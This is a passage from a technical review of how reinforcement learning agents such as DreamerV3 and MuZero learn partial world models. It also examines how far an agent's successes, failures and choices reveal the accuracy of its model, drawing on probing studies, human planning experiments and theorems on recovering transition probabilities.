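Their system learns an approximation to this minimal state. It builds on DreamerV3, an agent that compresses its observations into an internal state and learns to predict how that state will change. Feng and colleagues add a mask that gives each dimension of the internal state a weight between 0 and 1. The training objective favours masks that keep information that predicts the reward and identifies the task, and it penalises the mask's total size. The policy receives only the masked state. The agent also gathers data by probing, for example by lifting two cubes to detect a difference in weight that it could not see.

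Feng and colleagues used linear probes, simple predictors that try to read a known variable off the internal state, to find out what the mask kept in a simulated stacking task. The probes recovered the positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper, but not the size of the objects or whether the gripper was open. The researchers conclude that the system keeps what matters and discards the rest. The missing gripper state is an exception, since a robot that picks up cubes presumably needs to track whether it is holding one. The researchers acknowledge that the data contained this information and that their method had trouble extracting it.

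The policy's inputs also affected how it solved the task. With only positions, it picked up one cube and placed it on the other. When it also received orientations, it sometimes took a shortcut and rotated one cube directly onto the other.

The learned representations carried over to new tasks. After training on tasks such as unlocking a door and opening a drawer, the agent outperformed all the comparison systems at opening a door. It also learned to push a coffee cup, a task unlike any in its training. But the agent keeps learning on each new task, and its internal state can grow to include new variables. The results therefore show that a minimal model is a good starting point for learning, but not that it already contained what the new task required.

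### What training puts into a model

The task determines what a model needs, but other parts of training also affect what it contains. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) separates three questions about a variable: whether any training signal could identify it, whether the trained model's internal state contains it, and, if several signals could have supplied it, which one the model relies on.

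In the main experiment, a DreamerV3-style model received images that depended on four slowly changing numbers and a much more conspicuous distractor. The model learned to reconstruct the images and to predict a target computed from the four numbers. Vakalis measured how much information about the numbers the model retained using $R^2$, the share of their variation that a linear probe could predict. A probe on the images reached about 0.85. A probe on the model's internal state reached 0.765 when the target was all four numbers, but only 0.10 when the target was a single fixed combination of them.

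Vakalis then varied the number of independent combinations the model had to predict from one to four. Each time, the probes recovered as many of the numbers as there were combinations. Giving a single combination more weight in training did not let the probes recover a second number. The pattern also held, on average over three training runs, when the targets were values. This pattern resembles the dimension bound of Grimm and colleagues, in which each further independent function leaves less of the model undetermined.

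However, an agent that learns from images can model much more of its environment than its task requires. In another environment, where all four numbers were plainly visible in every image, a model trained only to reconstruct the images retained all four, and training it to predict values as well added nothing.

A partial model can also leave out information that its data would have revealed. In one experiment by Vakalis, a number controlled how strongly each observation depended on the previous one. A simple calculation on successive images recovered this number with an $R^2$ of 0.81, but no probe could find it in the internal states of five models trained to predict the next observation. Tracking it would have reduced their training loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis trained the same kind of model to predict the number directly, the probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.78 in one run. In another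 run, the model memorised its training episodes until Vakalis gave the new target ten times as much weight.

To study competing signals, Vakalis made one variable available both from single images and from the system's response to actions over time, so that the model could learn it from either source alone. Vakalis predicted that, with both available, the model would rely on the source whose removal would increase training loss more. It relied on the images even when removing the other source would have increased the loss more. In a borderline setting, the source that required tracking changes over time passed the probe's threshold in 9 of 20 training runs with the same architecture and data. So even a complete description of an agent's training may not be enough to tell what its model contains.

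These are small, artificial environments, and a weak linear probe can miss information that a network stores in another form.

### What people leave out when they plan

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, looked for partial models in people, without access to anything like a network's internal state. Participants moved a dot through mazes on a screen. Each maze had a fixed cross-shaped wall in the middle and blue obstacles whose positions changed every time. According to the researchers' theory, people choose a set $c$ of obstacles to consider and plan as if the others were not there. The value of a representation is

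$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the resulting plan works in the real maze and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles considered. Ignoring an obstacle in a far corner saves effort and costs nothing. Ignoring one that blocks a tempting shortcut produces a plan that runs into it.

The participants' routes alone could not test this theory, because someone who ignores the far corner takes the same route as someone who considers it. In the initial experiment, the researchers therefore also asked participants to rate, after each maze, how aware they had been of every obstacle. The 161 participants, who each completed 12 mazes with seven obstacles per maze, reported more awareness of the obstacles they should consider according to the theory.

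A stricter version hid the obstacles as soon as the participant started to move. Afterwards, participants saw two possible locations and had to say which had contained an obstacle. Some obstacles in these mazes were important for planning but far from the best route, so passing close to them could not explain why participants remembered them. The theory again predicted how accurate and confident participants were.

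Two control groups answered the same questions without planning. One saw the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and the other followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route. The theory still helped predict the planners' answers after the researchers accounted for the control groups' answers. In another experiment, obstacles were invisible until participants moved the mouse over them, and the theory predicted which ones people inspected and for how long. It also remained a significant predictor alongside ten alternatives, including distance from the route and measures of ordinary search.

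This is strong evidence that people simplify, although the theory does not explain how they know which obstacles are worth considering before they have a plan. The experiments also relied on participants being able to answer questions about a maze as well as solve it. Many reinforcement learning agents produce only moves, so an experimenter who wants to know what these agents have left out has to give them other tasks.

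### Two competent agents in one maze

The choice of those other tasks can determine which agent looks ignorant. Suppose one agent has learned to leave the original maze as quickly as possible, and its model covers only "left" at the junction and rooms A and B. Another has learned to visit room D, and its model covers only "right" and rooms C and D. Both agents perform perfectly on their own tasks, and neither model contains a false prediction.

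If an experimenter asks both agents to visit D, the exit agent can't plan a route there and appears not to know how the maze works. If the experimenter asks them to leave quickly, the D agent goes right, the only way it knows, and takes three steps when two would be enough.

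## What kind of model does MuZero actually learn?

MuZero is the best-known agent that learns its model by predicting rewards and values instead of the next state. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented it as a successor to AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out where each move leads. MuZero isn't given the rules, so it learns a model from its own games and searches with that. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the source of the model, not the search, as the key difference between the two programs. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and beat the best earlier agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

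MuZero's training aims at value equivalence, but experiments in *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) show that its trained models fall well short of it. It is easy to confuse the aim with the result, and the paper itself describes the trained model as value equivalent when it introduces MuZero.

### From an observation to an action

The model has three parts, which train together as one neural network:

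- The encoding function $h$ turns recent observations into a latent state, a list of numbers inside the network: $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$. In Go these observations are the last eight board positions, and in Atari the last 32 screens along with the actions taken.
- The latent dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
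- The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value: $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps from the present. After the initial encoding, the model receives no further observations while it looks ahead.

In the exit task, a well-trained MuZero would encode the junction J as a latent state with value 0.9. Applying $g$ with "left" would give a reward of 0 and a latent state with value 1, and applying it again would give a reward of 1 and a latent state with value 0. MuZero's $g$ is deterministic, so "left" from J always leads to the same latent state, which can represent both A and B.

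MuZero chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures. Each simulation starts from the present latent state and moves down the tree, at each point taking the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the action's average value in the simulations so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried the action. The policy prior $P$ is the probability that $f$ assigns to the action, and $c$ is about 1.25. When a simulation reaches an untried action, MuZero uses $g$ and $f$ to add a new latent state to the tree, then updates the averages along the path. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then favours the actions tried most often.

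The policy prior strongly affects which futures the search examines. After 50 simulations, an untried action with a prior of 0.01 scores only about 0.09, because its $Q$ starts at 0. The search skips it as long as another action scores clearly higher.

MuZero's search excludes illegal moves only in the current position. Deeper in the search tree, a simulation can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after the game has ended.

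### What the loss does and does not constrain

Training uses stretches of recorded play. The model encodes the observation at time $t$ and then imagines $K = 5$ further steps, using the actions that the agent really took. The loss compares three predictions at each step with what happened:

$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \,\Big] + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

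The reward target $u$ is the reward the agent received. The policy target $\pi$ is the share of simulations the search gave to each action. The value target $z$ is the final result in a board game. In Atari, it is the discounted reward over the next $n$ steps plus the search's estimate of the value after that. The last term discourages large network weights, $\theta$.

MuZero's loss has no term that compares the latent state $s^k$ with the real state $k$ steps later, or with the latent state that $h$ would produce from the later observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues left out such a term so that the model would not have to store everything in an image. In the exit task, A, B and D could all share one latent state without raising the loss.

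The loss does have a proven connection with proper value equivalence, the condition that a policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Grimm and colleagues analysed a simplified loss, $\ell$, which omits the policy term, uses squared errors for the other two, and treats the search's value estimates as equal to the network's. They showed that

$$C\;\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\ell] \;\ge\; \big\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \big\rVert_{d_\pi}^2$$

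where $\pi$ is now the policy that generates the data and $C$ is a positive constant. Both sides weight each state by how often $\pi$ visits it ($d_\pi$). The right-hand side measures how far $K$ Bellman updates with the model move the policy's true value function, which a properly equivalent model would leave unchanged.

The proof breaks this error into parts that the loss measures. Updating $K$ times with the model adds up $K$ predicted rewards and a final predicted value, so the total error is at most the sum of the errors in those predictions. The loss measures these errors on individual runs, while the Bellman operator uses averages, but the bound still holds because the average of a squared error is never smaller than the square of the average error.

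Training uses the network's value estimate $v$ in place of the true $v_\pi$, which adds another error. The loss limits this error too. At $k = 0$ it compares $v$ with $n$ steps of real rewards plus a later estimate, and if $n$ real Bellman updates barely change $v$, then $v$ must be close to $v_\pi$. This step also assumes that the largest error of $v$ in any state is at most a fixed multiple of its average error over the states that $\pi$ visits.

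In practice the constant $C$ can be very large. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained agents on Atari games with $\gamma = 0.997$, $K = 5$ and $n = 5$. With these settings, the formula in the proof makes $C$ greater than 18,000. Even with a loss of 0.0001, the theorem would then allow a squared error of about 1.8, though the real error may be far smaller.

The bound also covers only the policy that generates the data, which is not enough to guarantee good planning. Grimm and colleagues tried to extend it by storing the agent's past policies and value functions and adding a loss term for them. This modestly raised the median score on the 57 Atari games.

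### How accurate are trained models?

To measure what the training achieves, He and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) for 100,000 steps, 30 on a non-random version of Lunar Lander for 1 million steps, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout for 500,000 steps, though a table in their appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. They saved copies of each agent during training.

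They compared the rewards that a sequence of $h$ actions really earns with the rewards that the model predicts for it:

$$\text{error} = \Big|\, \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_t^k \,\Big|$$

Here $h$ is the horizon in steps, $r$ is the real reward and $u$ is the predicted reward. The environments are deterministic, so each sequence has one true outcome. For a whole policy, the researchers averaged the differences over the sequences that the policy would produce, then took the absolute value. The measure leaves out MuZero's value estimates, so it isolates the quality of the model's look-ahead.

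The researchers began with the easiest case, each agent's own current policy, which had produced its training data. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. It grew even within the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) for which the model was unrolled during training, so the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy they had learned from. The flaw that Voelcker and colleagues found in MuZero's loss does not explain this error, since they showed that the loss is sound for deterministic models like these.

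Next, the researchers considered every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two actions, so there are 256 sequences from each state. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error, in all three environments and at every stage of training they examined. The pattern seemed to strengthen during training, perhaps because the agents' policies became more deterministic.

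Many of those sequences are ones no sensible agent would choose, so a further experiment looked only at policies the agents had during training. The researchers used the model from one training step to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies the agents later learned. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn different rewards. When the researchers extended the horizon to 50 steps in all three environments, the errors became much larger and the mismatch between models and policies became clearer.

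An agent may correct some of these errors by itself, because it will tend to try actions that its model overrates and collect data on the results. But it may never find out that its model underrates an action. For example, if the maze agent's model values "right" at 0.5 instead of 0.81, the agent goes left either way, so its ordinary play gives it little reason to revise the estimate.

### Can the agent plan with its model?

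MuZero's full search did substantially better than its policy prior alone throughout training. But the search also relies on the network's value estimates, so to isolate the model, He and colleagues replaced the value estimate at the end of each simulation with a random rollout, in which the model predicts the rewards of randomly chosen actions. They ran this search with the learned model and with the true environment, each with and without the policy prior. The version without the prior, which they call free search, starts by treating all actions as equally promising.

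| Environment | Learned model, free search | Learned model, search with the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far less well than with the true model | Beat the prior alone, but by much less than with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the prior alone, but by much less than with the true model |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but never beat the prior alone |

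This test is harsh because random actions include many of the unlikely sequences that the model predicts worst, and the Lunar Lander simulations could run to 128 steps, although training had unrolled the model for only 10. The failures do not show that MuZero plans badly when it has its value estimates. But in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, search with the true model improved on the prior much more under the same conditions, so the learned model itself was limiting the agents.

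The prior also kept the search away from the model's mistakes. On Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the model's prediction error along the futures that the search simulated was smaller with the prior than without it. The prior learns to imitate the agent's usual behaviour, so it directs the search towards actions that are common in the model's training data. He et al. suggest that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and only to a limited degree by letting the agent discover better ones.

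MuZero's model looks much better in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained agents up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and search with the learned model was as strong as AlphaZero's search with the real rules. MuZero still used its policy prior and value estimates in that comparison, so the result is good evidence that the model is accurate about moves a strong player would consider, but much weaker evidence about other moves. In Atari, the benefit of search levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the agents already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior.

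He and colleagues caution that their conclusions do not apply directly to other model-based agents, especially those that add terms to the loss. They suspect that training a model to reconstruct observations might help it generalise when data are scarce. Their environments were also deterministic and fully observable, and two were simple enough that the latent states contained only 8 or 10 numbers.

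### What do the latent states contain?

To examine the latent states directly, Guei and colleagues trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct the observation from the latent state. They could then compare the decoded observation with the real one after any number of imagined steps.

In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for a few steps and were blurred by step 20, but they still followed the general course of the real game. In Atari they went wrong sooner, especially beyond the five steps used in training. The errors were worst for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even from a fresh encoding of the real screen. Errors were also generally larger for positions from early in training, which the finished agents rarely reached. This fits what He and colleagues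 found about unfamiliar policies.

Some simulated states had no real counterpart. In one Gomoku search, Black had already won, but the simulation continued until White also completed a row of five. The decoded boards became blurry, yet the model still predicted a win for Black. Across 500 games, its values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. A model can therefore predict values accurately even where its predicted dynamics are meaningless.

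Guei and colleagues also found that search tolerates errors in part because it averages the values of many imagined states. In Go and Gomoku, the overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. Performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman still fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations.

The decoder's training also shaped these agents' latent states, so they were not quite standard MuZero agents. In Atari, Guei and colleagues gave the decoder's loss a weight of 25 and added another term that pulled imagined latent states towards the encodings of real ones. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that a similar reconstruction loss made MuZero's model more faithful without fundamentally changing the role of planning. An ordinary MuZero agent probably retains less of the screen than these agents did.

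Under some conditions, MuZero-style training recovers the full dynamics. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, studied linear systems in which the agent receives noisy measurements and incurs a cost quadratic in the state and the action. Their method learns latent states by predicting future costs, without reconstructing the measurements. They proved that, with enough data, it recovers the system's dynamics up to a rotation or reflection of the coordinates, which can't be determined from the costs. The method may rotate the current and next states differently, so it needs an extra step to align them. Tian and colleagues point out that MuZero avoids this problem by predicting several steps ahead.

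The proof relies on two conditions that usually don't hold for MuZero. The agent must collect its data with random actions, so that the data do not favour one policy, and every dimension of the state must eventually affect the cost, which rules out irrelevant features like the colour of the lamp in the maze. MuZero learns from data collected by a policy that becomes more selective as it improves, in games where much of the screen may have no effect on the score.

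### Why ordinary play flatters the model

In ordinary play, an agent mainly follows the action sequences that its model predicts most accurately. Anyone who judges the model by the agent's play, or by the model's predictions on recorded games, will therefore tend to overrate it. In some Atari games, the play may provide little evidence about the model, because the policy prior can produce good moves without look-ahead.

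The free-search experiment exposed the models' weaknesses by replacing the policy prior, a change that requires access to the agent's internals. A behavioural test can only approximate this, for example by forcing the agent's first few moves or starting it in a position it would never reach by itself. If the agent then plays badly, the model may be at fault, but the policy prior and value estimates come from the same training data and may be just as unreliable in such positions.

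## What does success or failure on a single task show?

An agent that always leaves the maze by the fastest route reveals nothing about how often "left" leads to room B, because A and B are equally good for getting out. That probability matters under a different reward. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering B, $c$ for entering C, where $c$ is between 0 and 1, and nothing otherwise. "Right" is then worth $c$, and "left" is worth the probability of landing in B. The agent gets either reward on its first move, so discounting doesn't affect the comparison.

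Suppose two agents plan perfectly and differ only in their models' predictions for "left". The accurate agent's model correctly gives room A a probability of 0.7 and room B 0.3. The fifty-fifty agent's model gives each room 0.5.

| Reward for entering C | Accurate agent | Fifty-fifty agent | Fifty-fifty agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Left | Left | 0 |
| 0.4 | Right | Left | 0.1 |
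| 0.6 | Right | Right | 0 |

Only the task with $c = 0.4$ separates them. The fifty-fifty agent goes left in that task because it expects 0.5, but it gets 0.3 on average, a quarter less than the 0.4 it could have had.

If an experimenter draws $c$ at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the agents choose differently only when $c$ falls between 0.3 and 0.5. That happens with probability 0.2. The fifty-fifty agent's average loss over all such tasks is

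$$\int_{0.3}^{0.5} (c - 0.3)\, dc = 0.02.$$

The accurate agent averages 0.545, so the fifty-fifty agent loses less than 4% of the achievable reward, even though its estimate for B is two-thirds too high. An agent whose estimate of this probability is off by $\varepsilon$ chooses wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ and loses $\varepsilon^2/2$ on average. Halving the error cuts the average loss to a quarter, so small errors are hard to detect from scores. Individual scores are also noisy. At $c = 0.4$, in 30% of runs the wrong choice earns a reward of 1, which is more than the right choice ever earns.

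A failure doesn't show how large the model's error is either. At $c = 0.31$, an agent goes the wrong way whether its model gives B a probability of 0.32 or 1. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that an arbitrarily small error in a model can reverse which action looks best. At the junction, a reversal this close to a tie loses the agent only 0.01.

### Choices reveal less than values

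The fifty-fifty agent's choice shows only whether its value estimate for "left" is above or below $c$. If the agent reported its value estimates, they would identify it whatever $c$ was, because its estimate for "left" would always be 0.5.

Even a correct value estimate is consistent with many models, as in the exit task. When $c = 0.4$, an agent that values "left" at 0.3 might believe that "left" leads to C three-quarters of the time and never to B, since 0.75 × 0.4 is also 0.3.

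Making the single task longer or more complicated doesn't necessarily yield more information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* explains why. If "left" is the best action in some state of an environment, swapping the consequences of "left" and "right" in that state gives another possible environment, in which "right" is best. By this symmetry, with $n$ states and $m$ actions, each of the $m^n$ possible policies is optimal in an equal share of all environments. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to 1 in $m^n$, which is 1 in 64 for six states and two actions.

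The share is the same for any reward that varies between states, any discount factor and, with minor exceptions, any task length. The calculation assumes that the observer learns the agent's action in every state, but someone who watches a few runs usually learns less.

### Goals that must be met at once

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for agents that pursue only immediate goals. An immediate goal is a set of acceptable next states, and the agent succeeds if its first action leads to one of them. According to the theorem, even if we know the optimal action for every such goal in every state, any given transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

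The maze has six locations, so there are 64 possible sets of targets at the junction. If the set contains C, "right" is a best action. If it contains A or B but not C, "left" is best. Otherwise neither action can succeed. None of this depends on the odds of A against B, as long as both are possible, so the accurate agent and the fifty-fifty agent both choose a best action for all 64 sets.

The proof starts from a complete table of the agent's choices and works back to the environments in which those choices would be optimal. In one such environment, the probabilities of moving from each state to the next don't depend on the agent's action. Every action is then equally good for every goal, so any table of choices is optimal. These probabilities can take any value, so we can't use the table to rule any value out.

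This result doesn't depend on ties. Suppose that 99% of the time a gust of wind carries the agent to a random room, whatever it does, and that the rest of the time the real maze determines where it goes. The remaining 1% still determines which action is better for each goal, so the best choices are the same as before. But the wind can favour any room, so the transition probabilities can be almost anything. The agent's choices show that "left" is more likely than "right" to reach B, but not how likely either is.

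The task with $c$ could distinguish the two agents because it offers a graded reward, which the theorem's yes-or-no goals exclude. An experimenter could vary $c$ and find that the accurate agent switches from "left" to "right" at 0.3. But the experimenter can read this as the probability of B only if they know that "left" never leads to C. If "left" led to C half the time, to A 35% of the time and to B 15% of the time, it would be worth $0.15 + 0.5c$. That exceeds $c$ only when $c$ is below 0.3, so the agent would switch at the same point. Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities from choices alone by using goals with several steps.

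### False passes and false failures

A verdict about an agent's model can therefore go wrong in several ways:

| Result | What lies behind it | Example at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | A stored rule and no model | An agent told to leave quickly follows the rule "always go left" |
| Pass | A wrong model | The fifty-fifty agent goes left at $c = 0.2$ |
| Failure | A good model and poor planning | An agent with an accurate model never considers "right" at $c = 0.4$ |
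| Failure | A good model and a misread goal | An agent with an accurate model reads $c = 0.4$ as 0.2 and goes left |
| Failure | No information about something the agent never needed | An agent trained only to leave the maze goes left at $c = 0.4$ |

At $c = 0.4$, all three failures produce the same move as the fifty-fifty agent's error.

The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic example of a stored rule in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that passes the Turing test, a typed conversation with a judge, by looking up its replies in a store of all possible conversations of a fixed length. Such a machine would be absurdly large, but the stored rule for a single task can be as short as "always go left".

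A wrong model can pass even a test that checks its predictions directly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows this for models written as code. A language model writes the rules of a game as a program, and a search algorithm uses the program to plan. The usual test accepts the program if it correctly predicts every transition in a sample of random games. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak to a small board game that decides the result by material when a game reaches its length limit. This rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of those played competently.

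A program without the rule can pass the test with a perfect score, and it is right about at least 98% of the states that its planner visits. To measure how much the missing rule affects play, Aguilar Martín had a hand-built equivalent of the program play 4,800 games against a planner that used the true rules. It scored 40.4%, counting draws as half a win, while a planner with the full rules scored 49.5%. Someone judging the program by its play alone would need roughly 120 games before a gap of that size reached two standard errors.

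If a share $\rho$ of random games triggers a rule, the chance that none of $N$ random games triggers it is $(1-\rho)^N$. For this rule, that chance is 60% with 20 games and 8% with 100. In Aguilar Martín's most extreme case, a game with hidden information, the faulty part of the model estimates what the player can't see. That part made no errors in 8,156 checks based on random play, yet the agent lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games in the test with one from a competent player exposed the fault.

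MuZero's models are most accurate about competent play and less accurate about unusual moves. Whether a flawed model passes a test depends on whether the test covers situations the model gets wrong.

Failures caused by poor planning are easiest to see when the agent can state the dynamics separately. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of ten games and five sample games of each. Gemini either chose every move itself or wrote the rules as a program, which a search algorithm used to run 1,000 simulations before each move. The search algorithm beat Gemini in all five games without hidden information, two of which the researchers had invented for the study.

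Gemini's programs for those five games were also accurate on new test games. So Gemini lost at games whose dynamics it could write out correctly, and its losses were not evidence that it didn't understand the rules. It may still have failed to use the rules properly when it chose moves. Some losses may have had nothing to do with the rules, since a player forfeited if it failed to give a valid move in time.

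The same study contains a false pass. Gemini's program for gin rummy got more than a fifth of the test transitions wrong, but the search algorithm using it still played at least as well as Gemini did directly. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's very weak play, noting that it often forfeited.

An agent can also fail when it has access to perfect predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language models, released in 2024 and 2025, on tasks such as Sokoban and steering a robot arm. The models could try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting for real. Most models, apart from the GPT-5 family, did worse on average with the copy than without it. Some hardly ever used it, and others ran unhelpful tests in it or misinterpreted the results. Because the copy was an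 external tool, the experiment shows little about what the agents had learned. But it does show that a low success rate is weak evidence about the quality of the predictions available to an agent.

When an agent fails on structure it never needed, it really does lack the information, but this does not show that it has no world model at all. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) points to an extreme case in which an agent can act optimally without knowing anything about the underlying world. This is possible if the agent's goals concern only its observations and its own actions, and its observations carry no information about the state.

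### Does it help to watch for longer?

An observer who watches more episodes often learns more about the environment without learning more about the agent. At $c = 0.2$, the observer could estimate very precisely from a million runs how often "left" leads to B, but the accurate agent and the fifty-fifty agent would both go left every time.

Zhu and colleagues prove that watching can also fail to show whether a poor result comes from the agent's model or from its planning. They split the agent's shortfall into two parts:

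$$J^* - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\big(J^* - J(\pi^\circ)\big)}_{\text{planning}} + \underbrace{\big(J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi)\big)}_{\text{model}}$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward of a policy and $J^*$ is the best achievable. The agent follows $\hat\pi$ when it plans with its own model, and would follow $\pi^\circ$ if it planned the same way with a perfect model.

The proof uses an example that amounts to a choice between three doors and a prize worth 1. Door 1 never leads to the prize, door 2 leads to it with probability $1-\lambda$, and door 3 always does. According to the agent's model, no door leads to the prize. Its planner compares only doors 1 and 2 and picks door 1 if they tie. The agent therefore always takes door 1 and gets 0, when it could have got 1 from door 3.

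With a perfect model, the same planner would take door 2 and earn $1-\lambda$ on average. So $\lambda$ of the loss is due to planning, because the planner ignores door 3, and $1-\lambda$ is due to the model. The loss is due entirely to the model if $\lambda = 0$ and entirely to the planner if $\lambda = 1$, but in both cases the agent takes door 1 and gets nothing in every episode.

In the worst case, even an observer who fully knows the planner and the learned model can do no better than to guess that the two are equally responsible. If the observer must blame only one, they can't guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss. The ambiguity comes entirely from a door that the agent never tries. The model's predictions about door 1 are correct, so checking them against the recorded episodes would reveal no error.

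This example assumes that the observer doesn't know what lies behind door 2. That is realistic for an agent that works on websites or in the physical world, but not for one in a maze that the experimenter built. Zhu and colleagues therefore give a variant in which the environment is fixed but the observer doesn't know how the planner would act with a perfect model, and the same limits apply there.

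Opening door 2 repeatedly would settle the original case. In a simulated version, Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of worlds. The worlds in each pair shared a learned model and a record of past episodes but differed in the effect of one untried action. Evidence about that action raised the accuracy of their attributions from 50.25% to 100%. The theorem is a worst-case result, and an agent that varies its actions would reveal more about its model. But a competent agent usually ends up repeating a few good actions, after which further episodes add little evidence.

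### How much do novel, long tasks help?

According to *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), the best argument against a behavioural test like Turing's is that the machine may have memorised its answers. Memorisation is much less plausible if the tasks are new to the agent and take many steps. Suppose a maze has 100 rooms and each task is to visit ten of them in a given order, with repeats allowed. There are $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, such tasks, far too many to store in a table with a separate entry for each.

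There are too many tasks for the agent to store a table of whole tasks, but it could still use a table of 10,000 entries that gives the best first move for each pair of current room and next target. By pursuing one target at a time, it could complete all $10^{20}$ tasks optimally without storing any transition probabilities. The experimenter also has to know what the agent has already met. A reward of 0.37 for entering C may be new to the agent, but the rule "go left if $c$ is below 0.3" handles that value as well as any other.

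Novel, long tasks are also worse at exposing wrong models than at exposing stored rules. Richens and colleagues note that planning for longer sequences of sub-goals requires a more accurate model, because errors compound. But only errors that affect the sequence can compound, so an error about A and B doesn't reduce success in the exit task. In Aguilar Martín's experiment, the games lasted many moves, and the planner with a missing rule still scored 40%.

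Longer tasks also make failure harder to interpret, because planning has more chances to go wrong. An agent that has a perfect model but picks the right move 95% of the time will complete a 20-move task that allows no errors only 36% of the time.

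## Which tasks would pin down the whole transition model?

A task can expose the fifty-fifty agent only if the agent's error about rooms A and B makes it perform much worse, and repetition can have that effect. Suppose the agent has to go left at the junction 21 times, over as many runs through the maze as it needs. Before it starts, it must commit to one of two outcomes, either that "left" leads to A at most 11 times or that it does so more than 11 times. The accurate agent expects about 15 arrivals in A and chooses "more than 11", which is right 93% of the time. The fifty-fifty agent expects 10 or 11 and chooses "at most 11", which is right only 7% of the time. When the experimenter drew the reward for room C at random, the same error lost the agent less than 4% of the achievable reward.

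Richens and colleagues use goals like this to prove their main theorem, which recovers the transition kernel from a competent agent's choices.

### What the theorem assumes and proves

The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent must be able to observe the state and to get from any state to any other. The maze meets these conditions if we count the restart, which takes the agent from E back to J, as a transition.

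A sub-goal requires one of a set of acceptable states or actions to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, whose length is the goal depth, and "or" can join several sequences into one goal. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent is goal-conditioned and deterministic, so the same goal and history always produce the same action. If its failure rate is $\delta$, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth $n$ is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 must achieve it at least 30% of the time.

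Let $p$ be the true probability of a transition and $\hat p$ the estimate that an experimenter works out from the agent's choices. Theorem 1 guarantees that

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the probability of 0.7 that "left" leads to A, this gives:

| Goal depth | Attempts at "left" | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 21 | 0 | 0.10 |
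| 43 | 21 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 4,201 | 2,100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4,201 | 2,100 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

When the failure rate is 0, the bound equals one standard deviation of the share of attempts that lead to A. This share varies less as the number of attempts grows, so deeper goals give a tighter bound.

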